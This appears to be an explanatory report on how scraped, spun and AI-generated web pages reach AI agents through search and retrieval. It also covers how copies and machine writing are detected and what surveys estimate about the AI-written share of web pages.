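# Scraped, Spun and AI-Generated Web Pages as Sources for AI Agents

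## What are scraped, spun and AI-generated pages, and how do they reach an AI agent?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Mode answer many questions by searching the web. An AI agent is a language model that searches by itself, opens and reads pages, and uses what it finds to write an answer or carry out a task. Its answers depend heavily on those pages, and many web pages are produced without a reporter, expert or eyewitness. Software copied or reworded text from another site, or a language model wrote the text, often for an owner who earns money from each visit.

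A scraped page carries text that software copied from another site, usually without permission. A spun page carries someone else's text, reworded. On an AI-generated page, a language model wrote or substantially edited the main text. Much of this material comes from content farms, which are sites, or groups of sites under one owner, that publish cheap text in bulk to attract search traffic, advertising money or links. Ardi and Heidemann (2014), in *Web-scale Content Reuse Detection (extended)*, describe copied text as filler for advertisements, spam and link farms, which are sites that exist to raise other sites in search results by linking to them.

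An invented case shows how the categories overlap. The Calderwick Courier, a local paper, reports that the council will close the Mill Lane swimming pool from 3 March until mid-June to repair the roof. One site copies the report word for word, producing a scraped page. Another runs the copy through a language model, which rewords it and changes "until mid-June" to "until further notice". This page is both spun and AI-generated. A third site has a model write "Swimming in Calderwick: 2026 guide" from whatever it finds, including the rewrite. The guide is AI-generated but doesn't closely follow any one source. Someone who finds all four pages may take them for four independent sources, though only the Courier's reporter spoke to the council.

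Researchers define "substantially edited" differently. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counts a website as machine-made only if language models generated most of its prose with little human input. The study excludes sites where a person wrote the text and a model then polished it.

### From stitched sentences to language models

Machine-made pages are much older than ChatGPT. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* grew out of the discovery of many spam pages on a handful of German web servers. Software had assembled each page from a large stock of grammatical German sentences. The researchers then looked for the same technique in other collections, including one of 151 million pages from December 2002.

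Spinning software followed. Zhang, Wang and Voelker, in *DSpin* (2014), bought a leading program, The Best Spinner, for $77 and reverse-engineered it. The program turns an article into a template that lists alternatives for each replaceable word, such as {Home|House|Residence|Household}, and then picks one word from each group. One article can yield thousands of versions. The alternatives came from a hand-made dictionary of 750,114 synonyms. The manual advised changing at least one word in four, because popular duplicate checkers compared runs of four words or more. Hardly anyone needed to read the results, because spammers posted them on other people's wikis and blogs to carry links to a site they wanted to promote, believing that search engines would count the links in its favour. In a sample of heavily abused wikis, 52% of the English content pages were spun. One seller offered to spin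 and post 500 articles for $5.

The content farms of about 2010 instead paid people to write. Nicholas Spangler, a laid-off newspaper reporter, wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review about working for the largest of them, Demand Media. The company chose topics using search data and advertising prices, then offered them to some 10,000 freelancers, typically for $3 to $15 a story. It published more than 5,000 pieces a day. Spangler's first article, on the medicinal uses of a conifer, took three hours and earned him $15. He called it "possibly wrong" because he had not spoken to a doctor. When he was assigned a guide to setting up a pony ride with no ponies, he suggested renting a pony, and the editor returned the draft.

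Search engines supplied much of these companies' traffic, so a change in ranking could hurt them. Early in 2011 Google's Matt Cutts defined content farms as "sites with shallow or low-quality content" and acknowledged that users wanted stronger action, Gizmodo Australia reported. On 24 February, Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced a ranking change that pushed down sites that copied from others or added little. The change applied only in the United States at first and noticeably affected 11.8% of queries there. Weintraub (2011), in *Google cuts its content farm subsidy*, read it as aimed directly at such results, though its effect on Demand Media was not yet clear. By August Google was publicly calling the change Panda, and its *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported that it affected 6% to 9% of queries in most other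 languages.

The economics shifted again after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. To build test material, He and Govindan had language models write new main text for 1,172 websites, at about 15 pages each, on a budget of $300, or less than two cents a page. Spinning had already cut the price of an article to a cent, so the saving is over hiring a human freelancer. For about the price of a spun article, a site owner can now buy one that reads as smoothly as Demand Media's $15 story.

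### One question, step by step

Suppose that in April someone asks an assistant whether the Mill Lane pool is open this week. The model first turns the question into search queries. In Google's version, called query fan-out, the model issues several related queries at once, so a question about a weedy lawn might also produce "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The wording of the queries affects which pages are likely to come up. A query with "council notice" in it would probably bring up the council's own announcement, while "Calderwick swimming 2026" matches the title of the machine-written guide almost exactly. Content farms can write a page for every query they predict, though Google's spam rules forbid this when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

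The queries go to a search index, an organised record of pages that a crawler visited earlier. Only indexed pages can appear in results, so a search engine can block a bad page for every question by leaving it out of the index. Google's AI features can use a page only if it is in the index and eligible to appear in ordinary search with a snippet. Search engines also compare pages to find near-copies. This check will probably catch the word-for-word copy of the Courier's report, but it will often miss the rewrite because spinning was invented to evade such checks.

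A ranker then orders the matching pages by how well they seem to fit the query. An agent usually reads only the top few results, so ranking a bad page low can be almost as effective as deleting it.

Next the system gets the text, either from the stored index or by opening the page live. If the Courier blocks AI companies' programs or keeps its reports behind a paywall, and the copying site does neither, the agent may be able to read only the copy. Very long files also get cut off. Google says its crawlers and fetchers ignore everything after the first 15 megabytes by default, and some products have lower limits.

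Next, a text extraction program strips out menus, advertisements and footers and keeps the main prose. It makes mistakes. For example, He and Govindan found that a widely used extraction tool had left disclaimer footers in the text of a Hewlett-Packard shopping site. Extraction can also remove things that would make a human visitor suspicious, such as a wall of advertisements around three paragraphs of text, so the Courier's report and the rewrite look much more alike after extraction than they did in a browser.

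The system places the extracted passages in the model's input, next to the question. Answering from documents fetched at the time of the question is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model can still ignore a passage that contradicts the others or looks unreliable. In the Calderwick case, it would have to detect that "until mid-June" and "until further notice" disagree, and use the newspaper's version. The model then writes the answer and attaches citations. A reader can click on a citation to check it, but a link to the guide doesn't show that the information originally came from the Courier.

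*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) shows how much can change between these stages. The researchers, who work at the search company NAVER, planted machine-written pages with false names and figures among real search results. When half or more of the available pages were planted, a keyword ranker gave them 19% to 24% of the top ten places, but they made up at most 0.5% of the pages that the answering model cited. Answer accuracy still fell from 68% to 66%. A ranker built on a language model kept nearly all the planted pages out of the top ten. However, these pages contained deliberate errors, and a model has much less to detect in a fluent page that is merely unoriginal.

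### How rankers score a page

BM25, a keyword formula from the 1990s that search systems still use widely, scores a page by the words it shares with the query. Each query word adds this amount to the page's score:

IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L/A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs on the page, L is the page's length, and A is the average length in the collection. The constants k and b are commonly about 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is. In a collection of a million pages, a word that occurs on 100 of them has an IDF of about 9.2, against 0.7 for a word that occurs on half of them, so a match on "Calderwick" adds far more to the score than a match on "open". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. On a page of average length, a word's score equals its IDF if it occurs once, 1.4 times the IDF if it occurs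 twice, and about twice the IDF if it occurs ten times, and it never reaches 2.2 times the IDF. Longer pages score lower for the same number of matches. A page therefore scores well if it uses the right rare words without too much padding, and anyone can write such a page. To imitate a content farm, Yu and colleagues instructed a cheap language model to work in rare keywords taken from the real pages.

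Embedding-based ranking compares texts by meaning. A neural network converts each page or passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and is trained to give texts about the same thing similar vectors. The system calculates the pages' vectors in advance, then calculates each query's vector when it arrives and finds the pages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which runs from −1 to 1. A search for "Is the pool shut?" can then find a report that says only "closed for repairs". Google tells site owners that they don't need to cover every phrasing, because its systems recognise synonyms and general meaning. This also helps spun pages, because swapping a word for its synonym can lower a page's BM25 score but leaves its vector close to that of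 the original.

Neither calculation accounts for who wrote the page or whether it is true. Large search engines add other signals, including links from other sites and site-wide quality scores like those Panda introduced. Some systems then use a language model to reorder the top-ranked results.

### Which programs collect the pages

AI companies send out programs for three purposes. Some crawlers gather text to train future models, others build a search index, and fetchers open particular pages to help answer a user's question. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, sorts the programs of OpenAI, Anthropic and the search company Perplexity this way in its *Bot reference*. Google's programs don't fit these categories as neatly.

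| Company | Gathers training text | Builds a search index | Opens a page for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |
| Google | its existing crawlers | Googlebot | Google-Agent |

Site owners use robots.txt, a small public file, to list the parts of a site that automated visitors should leave alone. OpenAI says the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person started the request, whereas Anthropic lets owners block Claude-User in the same way as its crawlers. If a site admits OpenAI's search and training crawlers, the company may use a single visit for both purposes. The developer Simon Willison (2026) complained in July that Google, and apparently Microsoft, use one robots.txt name for both, so a site cannot refuse training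 without leaving search. Google does offer a separate setting, Google-Extended, which it says lets sites manage whether their pages help improve its Gemini apps and some related services. The same crawlers still collect the pages whatever the setting.

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a shared signal that lets a site refuse all AI training at once. Cooper (2026) points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the proposal has no formal standing yet at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The signal also doesn't cover search or other uses of a page when an AI answers a question. A newspaper that adopts it will therefore keep appearing in AI answers, and so will any copies of its reports.

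Many developers also train on pages that someone else collected. Common Crawl is a public archive of billions of web pages, gathered roughly once a month, and both researchers and AI companies use it. It is the largest publicly available sample of the web, according to He and Govindan. The archive has gaps, partly because its crawler does not run pages in a browser, so a page that builds its text with scripts may arrive nearly empty. Publishers also block the crawler. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry's technical standards body, found that 41.3% of the sites it checked do so, more than block any other crawler on its list. Content farms have little reason to block it. If blocking is more common among publishers who pay reporters, it may gradually raise the share of copied and machine-written text in the archive, though the IPTC figures alone are not enough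 to establish this.

### Two ways back in

An answer can itself become a web page. Suppose the assistant tells its user that the Mill Lane pool is closed until further notice, and the user pastes this into a community site. A search crawler adds the new page to its index, and another agent retrieves it the next time someone asks about the pool. This cycle can repeat as fast as the index updates, without any change to a model. Yu and colleagues call what may follow retrieval collapse. Machine-written pages first crowd out other sources in search results, and then bad information gets through. They treat this as separate from anything that happens in training.

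The other loop runs through training and takes longer. A training crawler or Common Crawl collects the community page, and a developer includes it in the training text for its next model. The page can then influence answers without a search or a citation that a reader could follow. If this process repeats over several generations of models, it can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. A search engine can keep the community page out of later searches by dropping it from its index, but a model that has learned the wrong date may go on giving that date until the developer corrects or replaces the model.

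## How reliably can copied or machine-written pages be detected?

Telling the Calderwick pages apart involves detecting both copying and machine writing. A program can recognise a copy only by comparing it with the other page or a record of that page. It usually has to identify machine writing from the page's wording alone, unless the model's developer hid a watermark in the text. Programs find word-for-word copies with little computation and very few mistakes. They do much worse on reworded copies, and their accuracy on machine writing varies greatly with the page's language, length and type.

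### Finding copies

The simplest way to detect copies is to give each page a fingerprint, a short number that a hash function computes from a text of any length. Identical texts always get the same number, so a search engine can find exact copies among billions of pages by sorting the numbers. But this misses most real copies, because they nearly always differ somewhere, if only in a footer, and changing even one comma gives a completely different number.

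Comparing shingles, which are overlapping runs of, say, four words, can detect copying despite small differences. A program breaks each page into all its shingles, then calculates the pages' Jaccard similarity by dividing the number of shingles they share by the number of different shingles across both pages. For example, the sentence "The council will close the Mill Lane pool from 3 March until mid-June" has 13 words and therefore ten four-word shingles. If a copier changes "close" to "shut", four of the ten change and six stay the same. The two versions have 14 different shingles between them, so their similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. Changing every fourth word would leave no shared shingles, which explains the advice in The Best Spinner's manual.

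A billion pages make about 500 million billion pairs, far too many to compare like this. MinHash, which Andrei Broder developed for the AltaVista search engine in the 1990s, replaces each page's set of shingles with a short signature. It hashes every shingle on a page and keeps only the smallest value. The probability that two pages have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity. This is because every shingle on either page is equally likely to have the smallest value, and the pages' values match only if that shingle is on both. Repeating this with 128 hash functions gives 128 values per page, and the share that match estimates the similarity.

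The program can then split each signature into 16 bands of eight values and compare only pages that match on every value in at least one band. Two pages with similarity s meet this condition with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁶, which is about 95% at a similarity of 0.8 and 2% at 0.43.

Rewording by a language model defeats all of these methods. "Mill Lane pool will shut on 3 March and stay closed until further notice" shares no run of four words with the original, so its similarity is zero, although a human reader would easily see the connection. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser comparison, which turns phrases into vectors and counts a phrase in the new text as a match if its vector is close enough to that of any phrase in the original. This would probably link the rewrite to the Courier's report, but someone has to supply the report first, and comparing meanings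 takes far more computation than comparing numbers. It might also match two reporters' independent accounts of the same council meeting.

### Judging a page by its wording

Some detectors, called zero-shot detectors, need no examples of machine writing to learn from. They rely on language models' tendency to choose likely words. A model can calculate the probability of each token (a word or part of one) in a text, given the tokens before it. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. It is low for predictable text, so machine writing usually scores lower than human writing.

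An odd subject can upset this. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result scored 2.20, well above the average for human writing, because the model doing the scoring had not seen the request and gave a low probability to a capybara at a telescope. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by dividing by a baseline:

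B = log PPL / log X-PPL

log PPL = −(1/L) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ)

log X-PPL = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ q(v) × log p(v)

Here L is the number of tokens, and xᵢ is the token at position i. The probabilities p and q come from two closely related models, and v runs over every token in their vocabulary. The numerator measures how unlikely the actual words are. The denominator measures how unlikely the words would be, on average, if the second model had chosen each one. A low ratio means that the text is about as predictable as a model's own choices, whatever the subject. The capybara text scored 0.73, well below the cut-off of 0.901, so its baseline must have been about 3.0.

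In 2024 tests, the detector Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's writing while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. Low scores indicate machine writing, but Binoculars also gives them to text that models have memorised. Three of 11 famous human texts scored low enough to be classed as machine-written, and the US Constitution scored lowest at 0.76.

A trained classifier instead learns from labelled examples. Emi and Spero (2024) describe in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* how their company, Pangram, trains one. They pair human texts with "synthetic mirrors", machine-written texts on the same subjects, so that the classifier has to learn differences in style. They then find human texts that it wrongly flags as machine-written, and train it further on those texts and their mirrors.

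EditLens extends this approach to edited writing. Thai and colleagues, most of whom work at Pangram, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google edit human texts from before ChatGPT, using 303 different instructions. They measured how much each edited version differed from its original, then trained a detector to predict that difference from the edited version alone. The detector returns a score from 0, for human text, to 1, for fully AI-generated text. The score estimates how heavily a model changed the text, so 0.6 doesn't mean that a machine wrote 60% of the words.

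The best version of EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 0.904. This fell to 0.866 on emails and 0.850 on text from a new model, neither of which was in its training data. Surveys of the web mostly use a smaller, freely available version called Open Pangram.

The user still has to choose a cut-off score. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) counts any page that scores at least 0.2 as showing meaningful signs of AI. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats text that scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and text that scores higher as AI-generated. It also reports that the word "notably" is 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, which is the kind of difference a classifier can pick up.

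### From flagged pages to the true share

Suppose models wrote 1,000 of 10,000 pages. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% flags 900 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 90 of the 9,000 human-written pages, for a total of 990 pages, or 9.9%. About one flag in eleven is wrong. If models had written only 100 of the 10,000 pages, the same detector would flag 90 of those and 99 human-written pages, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

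The flagged share of 9.9% is close to the true 10% only because the 100 missed pages and the 90 false alarms nearly cancel out. In general:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example, (9.9 − 1) / (90 − 1) gives 10%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It corrects the total but doesn't show which flags are wrong.

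It also depends on knowing both error rates. If the false positive rate on these pages were 4.5%, the detector would flag 13.05% of them, and a researcher who assumed a rate of 1% would estimate the share at 13.5% instead of the true 10%. Tests on old web pages show that an error of this size is realistic.

### Accuracy on web pages

Detectors were erratic in early tests. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 of them on more than six million texts from 11 models, with each detector set, where possible, to flag 5% of human texts. Binoculars caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts but only 45.2% of those from MPT, an open model. Swapping some words for synonyms, as the old spinning programs did, cut Binoculars' overall detection rate from 79.6% to 43.5%, whereas paraphrasing by a model made almost no difference. ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged at least 16.9% of human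 texts at every setting.

The models that generated RAID's machine-written texts are now old, and its texts are not web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on web pages. They measured false positives on pages that Common Crawl had collected from 2019 to 2021, when language models wrote very little web text. To measure sensitivity, they had to use collections of text whose origin is known, including RAID.

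| Share of texts flagged | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| **AI text, rightly flagged** | | |
| Fully AI-generated, English (RAID) | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| Co-written by people and current models, English | 94.2% | 34.1% |
| AI-generated, other languages | 36.3% | 15.1% |
| **Human web pages, wrongly flagged** | | |
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English only, 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
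| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

The researchers set both detectors to wrongly flag 1% of human English text from a benchmark. On real English-only pages, the false positive rates were 3 to 4.5 times as high. Open Pangram's false positives clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them rather than what people had written. Pew Research Center used the same model, and it flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. The two teams chose different cut-offs and prepared the text differently, which probably explains much of the gap.

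Binoculars did far worse on recent pages than its RAID result suggests. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls. Newer models may write text that is less predictable to the 2023 language models Binoculars uses. Many of the pages may also be edited human writing, which Binoculars mostly misses, and some of Open Pangram's flags will be wrong.

Detectors are still weak on short text. Open Pangram needs at least 50 words, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words). Their error rates therefore don't apply to single comments, posts or reviews.

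Estimates for other languages are much less certain than for English. Open Pangram's sensitivity in those languages is so low that the correction formula divides by only about 0.37, which turns an error of one percentage point in the flagged share into an error of 2.7 points in the corrected estimate. The multilingual test set also uses machine-written text from 2023-era models and leaves out French, Spanish and Japanese.

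A detector's measured accuracy on edited text depends partly on what counts as AI-written. The Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of documents in which a model wrote less than a quarter of the text. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of those in which a model wrote over three quarters. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the commercial detector GPTZero made about ten times as many false positives when the researchers counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts as AI. Translated text is also hard to classify. Pangram reported that version 3.3 of its commercial detector wrongly flagged human text slightly more often when it had been through Google Translate. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that AI translations are outside the stated scope of version 4.1.

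The best commercial detectors are much more accurate. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041% and says that the detector misses 0.34% of AI text. Visokay and colleagues' results support the first figure better than the second. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 old web pages, but it caught only 70.8% of the AI text in other languages, and their figures imply that it missed about 13% of the AI text in RAID. RAID may be a harsh test, because it includes old models and unusual settings that a website owner is unlikely to use today. Cost is another obstacle, since Pangram charges by the word. Visokay and colleagues ran version 4 only on samples.

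Detectors also need regular updates as models change. Pangram released version 3.3 in May 2026 partly to catch more text from Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.4 or later. At least one classifier of whole websites has failed on sites made with 2026 models. Companies can change a detector without notice, so the research organisation Epoch AI used only the June 2026 versions in its tests.

General-purpose models have now caught up with specialised detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were 98% to 99% accurate at telling who wrote a text's prose, compared with 98% for Pangram 4.1 in the same tests. On a sample of 860 documents, where a model also had to tell whether the ideas came from a person or an AI, accuracy rose from 27% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 91% for current frontier models. False positives were more common on newer text, but some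 of these may be correct detections, since nobody can verify who wrote the newer text. For the same reason, researchers can confidently measure any detector's false positive rate only on old pages, and then have to assume that the rate still holds.

### What a flag does not show

A detector estimates how a text was written, not whether it is true. If the council asks a model to tidy up its closure notice, a detector may flag the notice even though it is the most authoritative page about the pool. The word-for-word copy of the Courier's report should pass as human-written, because a person wrote the original. A flag also doesn't mean that a page is badly written or useless. Dugan and colleagues point out that machine-generated text is often legitimate and harmless, and argue that detecting misinformation or abuse should take priority over detecting machine authorship.

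Finding a duplicate doesn't prove theft, because news agencies license the same story to many sites. Matching shingles (short sequences of words that appear on both pages) don't show which page came first or whether the owner gave permission.

Treating a detector's flag as proof can hurt people. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The story's author denies using AI.

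### One company's detectors

Much of the evidence about AI writing on the web depends on Pangram's detectors. Visokay and colleagues compare their study with three earlier surveys of general web pages, and at least three of these four studies rely mainly on Pangram. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), whose authors include Emi and Spero, does too. If Pangram's detectors make the same mistakes, several surveys can agree and still be wrong.

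Pew Research Center checked Open Pangram against the commercial Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them. That figure overstates how well they match, because most pages are human-written and two detectors that rarely flag anything will agree on most pages by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

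Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 missed 36% of the RAID texts that Open Pangram had missed, but only 4% of those it had caught. The two detectors' false positives did not overlap. Open Pangram flagged 1,593 of the old web pages that both were run on, and Pangram 4 flagged none of those 1,593. Checking one Pangram detector against another can therefore expose false positives, but is a poor way to find AI text that both miss. Unless researchers correct for those shared misses, their estimates of how much text is AI-written will tend to be too low. For this reason, Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their main estimate and paired Open Pangram with Binoculars, whose false positives were unrelated to Open Pangram's.

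The newspaper study provides a more independent check by running GPTZero, a rival company's detector, on 1,000 articles. Pangram had labelled half of them AI-generated and half human. GPTZero disagreed with only 10 of the 500 human labels, but it judged 108 of the 500 articles labelled AI-generated to be human. The researchers did not know who wrote those 108 articles, so they could not tell which detector was right.

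## What share of web pages is written by AI?

Visokay and colleagues estimate that by August 2026, a language model had written or edited some of the text on about a quarter of web pages at least a paragraph or so long. Other researchers have published figures of 10%, 35% and 50%, mostly because they counted different things. Some measured all the pages that existed at a given date, and others measured only newly published pages. AI text makes up a larger share of new pages because old human writing stays online for years.

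### All the pages that exist

Pew Research Center took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, dated from January 2021 to July 2026. The detector Open Pangram scored all 490,000 pages, and 10% of those in the July 2026 snapshot reached the cut-off of 0.2. The researchers did not correct this share for pages that the detector missed or wrongly flagged.

Many of those pages predate ChatGPT. Among pages published after its release, 35% showed signs of AI. The researchers could calculate this only for the 10% to 15% of pages whose code includes a publication date, and Pew Research Center cautions that these are not a random subset. Blog and news software usually adds a date automatically, while shops and home pages often have none. The 35% therefore probably describes new articles better than new pages in general.

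Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2019 and August 2026. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which made up 42% of what Common Crawl had collected. To include enough pages from the most prominent sites, they sampled prominent and obscure sites separately, then weighted the results by the number of pages in each group. They ran two detectors, Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on those with English text. They then used a statistical model to estimate the detectors' error rates and the share of AI text together. Their estimate for August 2026 was 23.6%, and under the model there was a 95% chance that the true share lay between 22.9% and 24.4%.

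The real uncertainty is wider than that. The model assumes that the detectors' accuracy shifted only once, after 2021. The team fitted 16 variants, and those that kept this assumption and let the share of AI text change over time gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. Assuming that accuracy never shifted gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a pilot on part of the data, the researchers let the false positive rate drift gradually, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. A rise in flags on recent pages can mean more AI writing or more false positives, and the flags alone can't distinguish them. The drifting version also had AI text declining late in the period, which is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, so the researchers were probably right to set it aside.

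It is much clearer that the share is rising than how large it is. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Pew Research Center's uncorrected counts also show growth speeding up. On .com sites, the flagged share rose from 4.7% in late 2024 to 6.6% a year later, then to 9.4% in 2026.

Simple word counts, which don't depend on a detector, also suggest that AI writing has increased. On dated pages published since ChatGPT's release, Pew Research Center found that em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and 2026. A group of words that are especially common in AI writing, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled in frequency by early 2024 but has hardly changed since. These counts can't be converted into a percentage of pages, because word use differs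 between model versions and people also pick up phrases from what they read.

### Newly published pages

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured the share of AI writing among new web pages, using the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages. They aimed to draw 10,000 pages a month from those the archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, with no more than one page from any site. They judged each page by its longest paragraph and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or wasn't in English. The commercial detector Pangram 3 classed about 35% of the pages from the first half of 2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

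The paper's "newly published websites" are newly archived pages. Some belong to old sites, and some may have been online for a while before the archive found them. Taking one page per site gives a dog walker's site the same weight as a newspaper with a million articles. Small sites carry more AI text than prominent ones, so this method probably gives a higher figure than a random sample of all new pages would.

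The highest estimates come from Graphite, an agency that helps companies attract traffic from search engines. Its first study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (October 2025), used a single detector, made by the company Surfer. According to the study, AI-generated articles overtook human-written ones in November 2024, though their share had been roughly level since May 2024.

The agency replaced that study in May 2026 with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. The researchers selected 55,400 English pages from Common Crawl that had a publication date, at least 100 words, and hidden code labelling them as articles, and that their own classifier recognised as articles or list-style articles. They averaged the results of three detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, counting an article as AI-generated if a detector attributed most of it to AI. GPTZero doesn't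 report proportions, so they counted every article it labelled "AI" or "mixed". The AI-generated share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. It has stayed close to 50% since early 2025, and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

Graphite suggests that growth stopped because publishers found that AI articles did poorly in search, but this is a guess about motives that the counts don't test. Counting past articles in a recent archive could also distort the shape of the curve. The measured AI share will be too low for earlier quarters if site owners delete failed AI articles sooner than human ones, and too low for recent quarters if they put new dates on old human articles. Nobody has measured how common either practice is.

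| Study | What it counts | Detector and cut-off | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Stock: English pages in Common Crawl, 10,000 per snapshot | Open Pangram, score of 0.2 or more | 10%, July 2026 |
| Pew Research Center, dated pages | Flow: pages in the same snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release | Same | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Stock: pages in any language with 500 or more characters of main text, 5.1 million over all snapshots | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 23.6%, August 2026 |
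| Visokay and colleagues, English only | Stock: the pages above on which Common Crawl found only English | Same | 32.8%, August 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Flow: newly archived English pages, one per site, with a paragraph of 100 or more words | Pangram 3, AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35%, mid-2025 |
| Graphite, October 2025 | Flow: 43,000 dated English articles | Surfer, more than half the text | About half, to May 2025 |
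| Graphite, May 2026 | Flow: 55,400 dated English articles | Average of three detectors, mostly AI | 49.9%, early 2026 |

The two flow figures near 35% describe different dates and different kinds of page, and both depend on detectors from Pangram, so their match, which Pew Research Center points out, is weaker confirmation than it looks. AI writing is also more common in articles than on most pages. Search Engine Journal mostly attributes the gap between Pew Research Center's and Graphite's figures to this difference, since a sample of all English pages includes forums, home pages and category pages, where people have less use for AI.

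### Can new AI writing level off while the total keeps rising?

Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reported the agency's second study as a sign that the flood had levelled off. The share of existing pages with AI text can keep growing even so. Suppose that 10 of 100 pages are AI-written, and that over a year 20 typical pages disappear and 20 new ones replace them, half of them AI-written. The web loses two AI-written pages and gains ten, so the share rises from 10% to 18%, although the AI share of new pages hasn't changed. In general:

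new stock share = old stock share + r × (flow share − old stock share)

Here r is the fraction of pages replaced. If the flow share stays at 50%, the stock share rises towards 50%, more slowly as it gets closer.

The surveys don't fit this simple model very well. According to Visokay and colleagues, the AI-written share of English-only pages rose from about 16% in January 2025 to 32.8% in August 2026. If half of new pages were AI-written, r would have to be (32.8 − 16) / (50 − 16), or about 0.5, meaning that half of all English pages of reasonable length were replaced in 19 months. Pew Research Center's figures suggest much slower turnover. If 35% of pages published after ChatGPT's release are flagged, along with about 1% of older pages and 10% of all pages, then only about a quarter of pages were published in the three and a half years since the release.

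Some of the growth may come from site owners who run existing pages through a language model, which adds AI text without adding a page. Common Crawl also visits a different mix of sites each time, so changes between snapshots partly reflect which sites it visited. Many new pages, such as product descriptions, aren't articles, so their AI share could still be rising while the share among articles stays flat. A study that revisited the same pages every few months could measure how much each of these matters.

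### Why do two surveys of the same archive disagree?

Even estimates that cover all existing pages, not just new ones, differ widely. Pew Research Center flagged 10% of English pages as AI-written, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages. Both teams used Open Pangram and Common Crawl snapshots taken a month apart.

| | Pew Research Center | Visokay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
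| Text given to the detector | Common Crawl's plain-text version of the page | Main text, without menus and footers |
| Minimum length | None stated | 500 characters |
| Cut-off | Score of 0.2, chosen to match Pangram 3.3 | Set to flag 1% of human benchmark texts |
| Weighting | Every English page equally likely to be picked | Groups of sites weighted by number of pages |
| Correction for errors | None | For both misses and false positives |

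Weighting probably explains very little, because both methods aim to count every page equally. The minimum page length matters much more. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 30.2% of pages with at least 300 words, but on only 15.2% of those with 50 to 149. They left out short and textless pages, which leaves 58% of all pages. If the excluded pages contain no detectable AI text and are as common in English as in other languages, counting them would lower the share of English pages with AI text from 32.8% to 19.0%.

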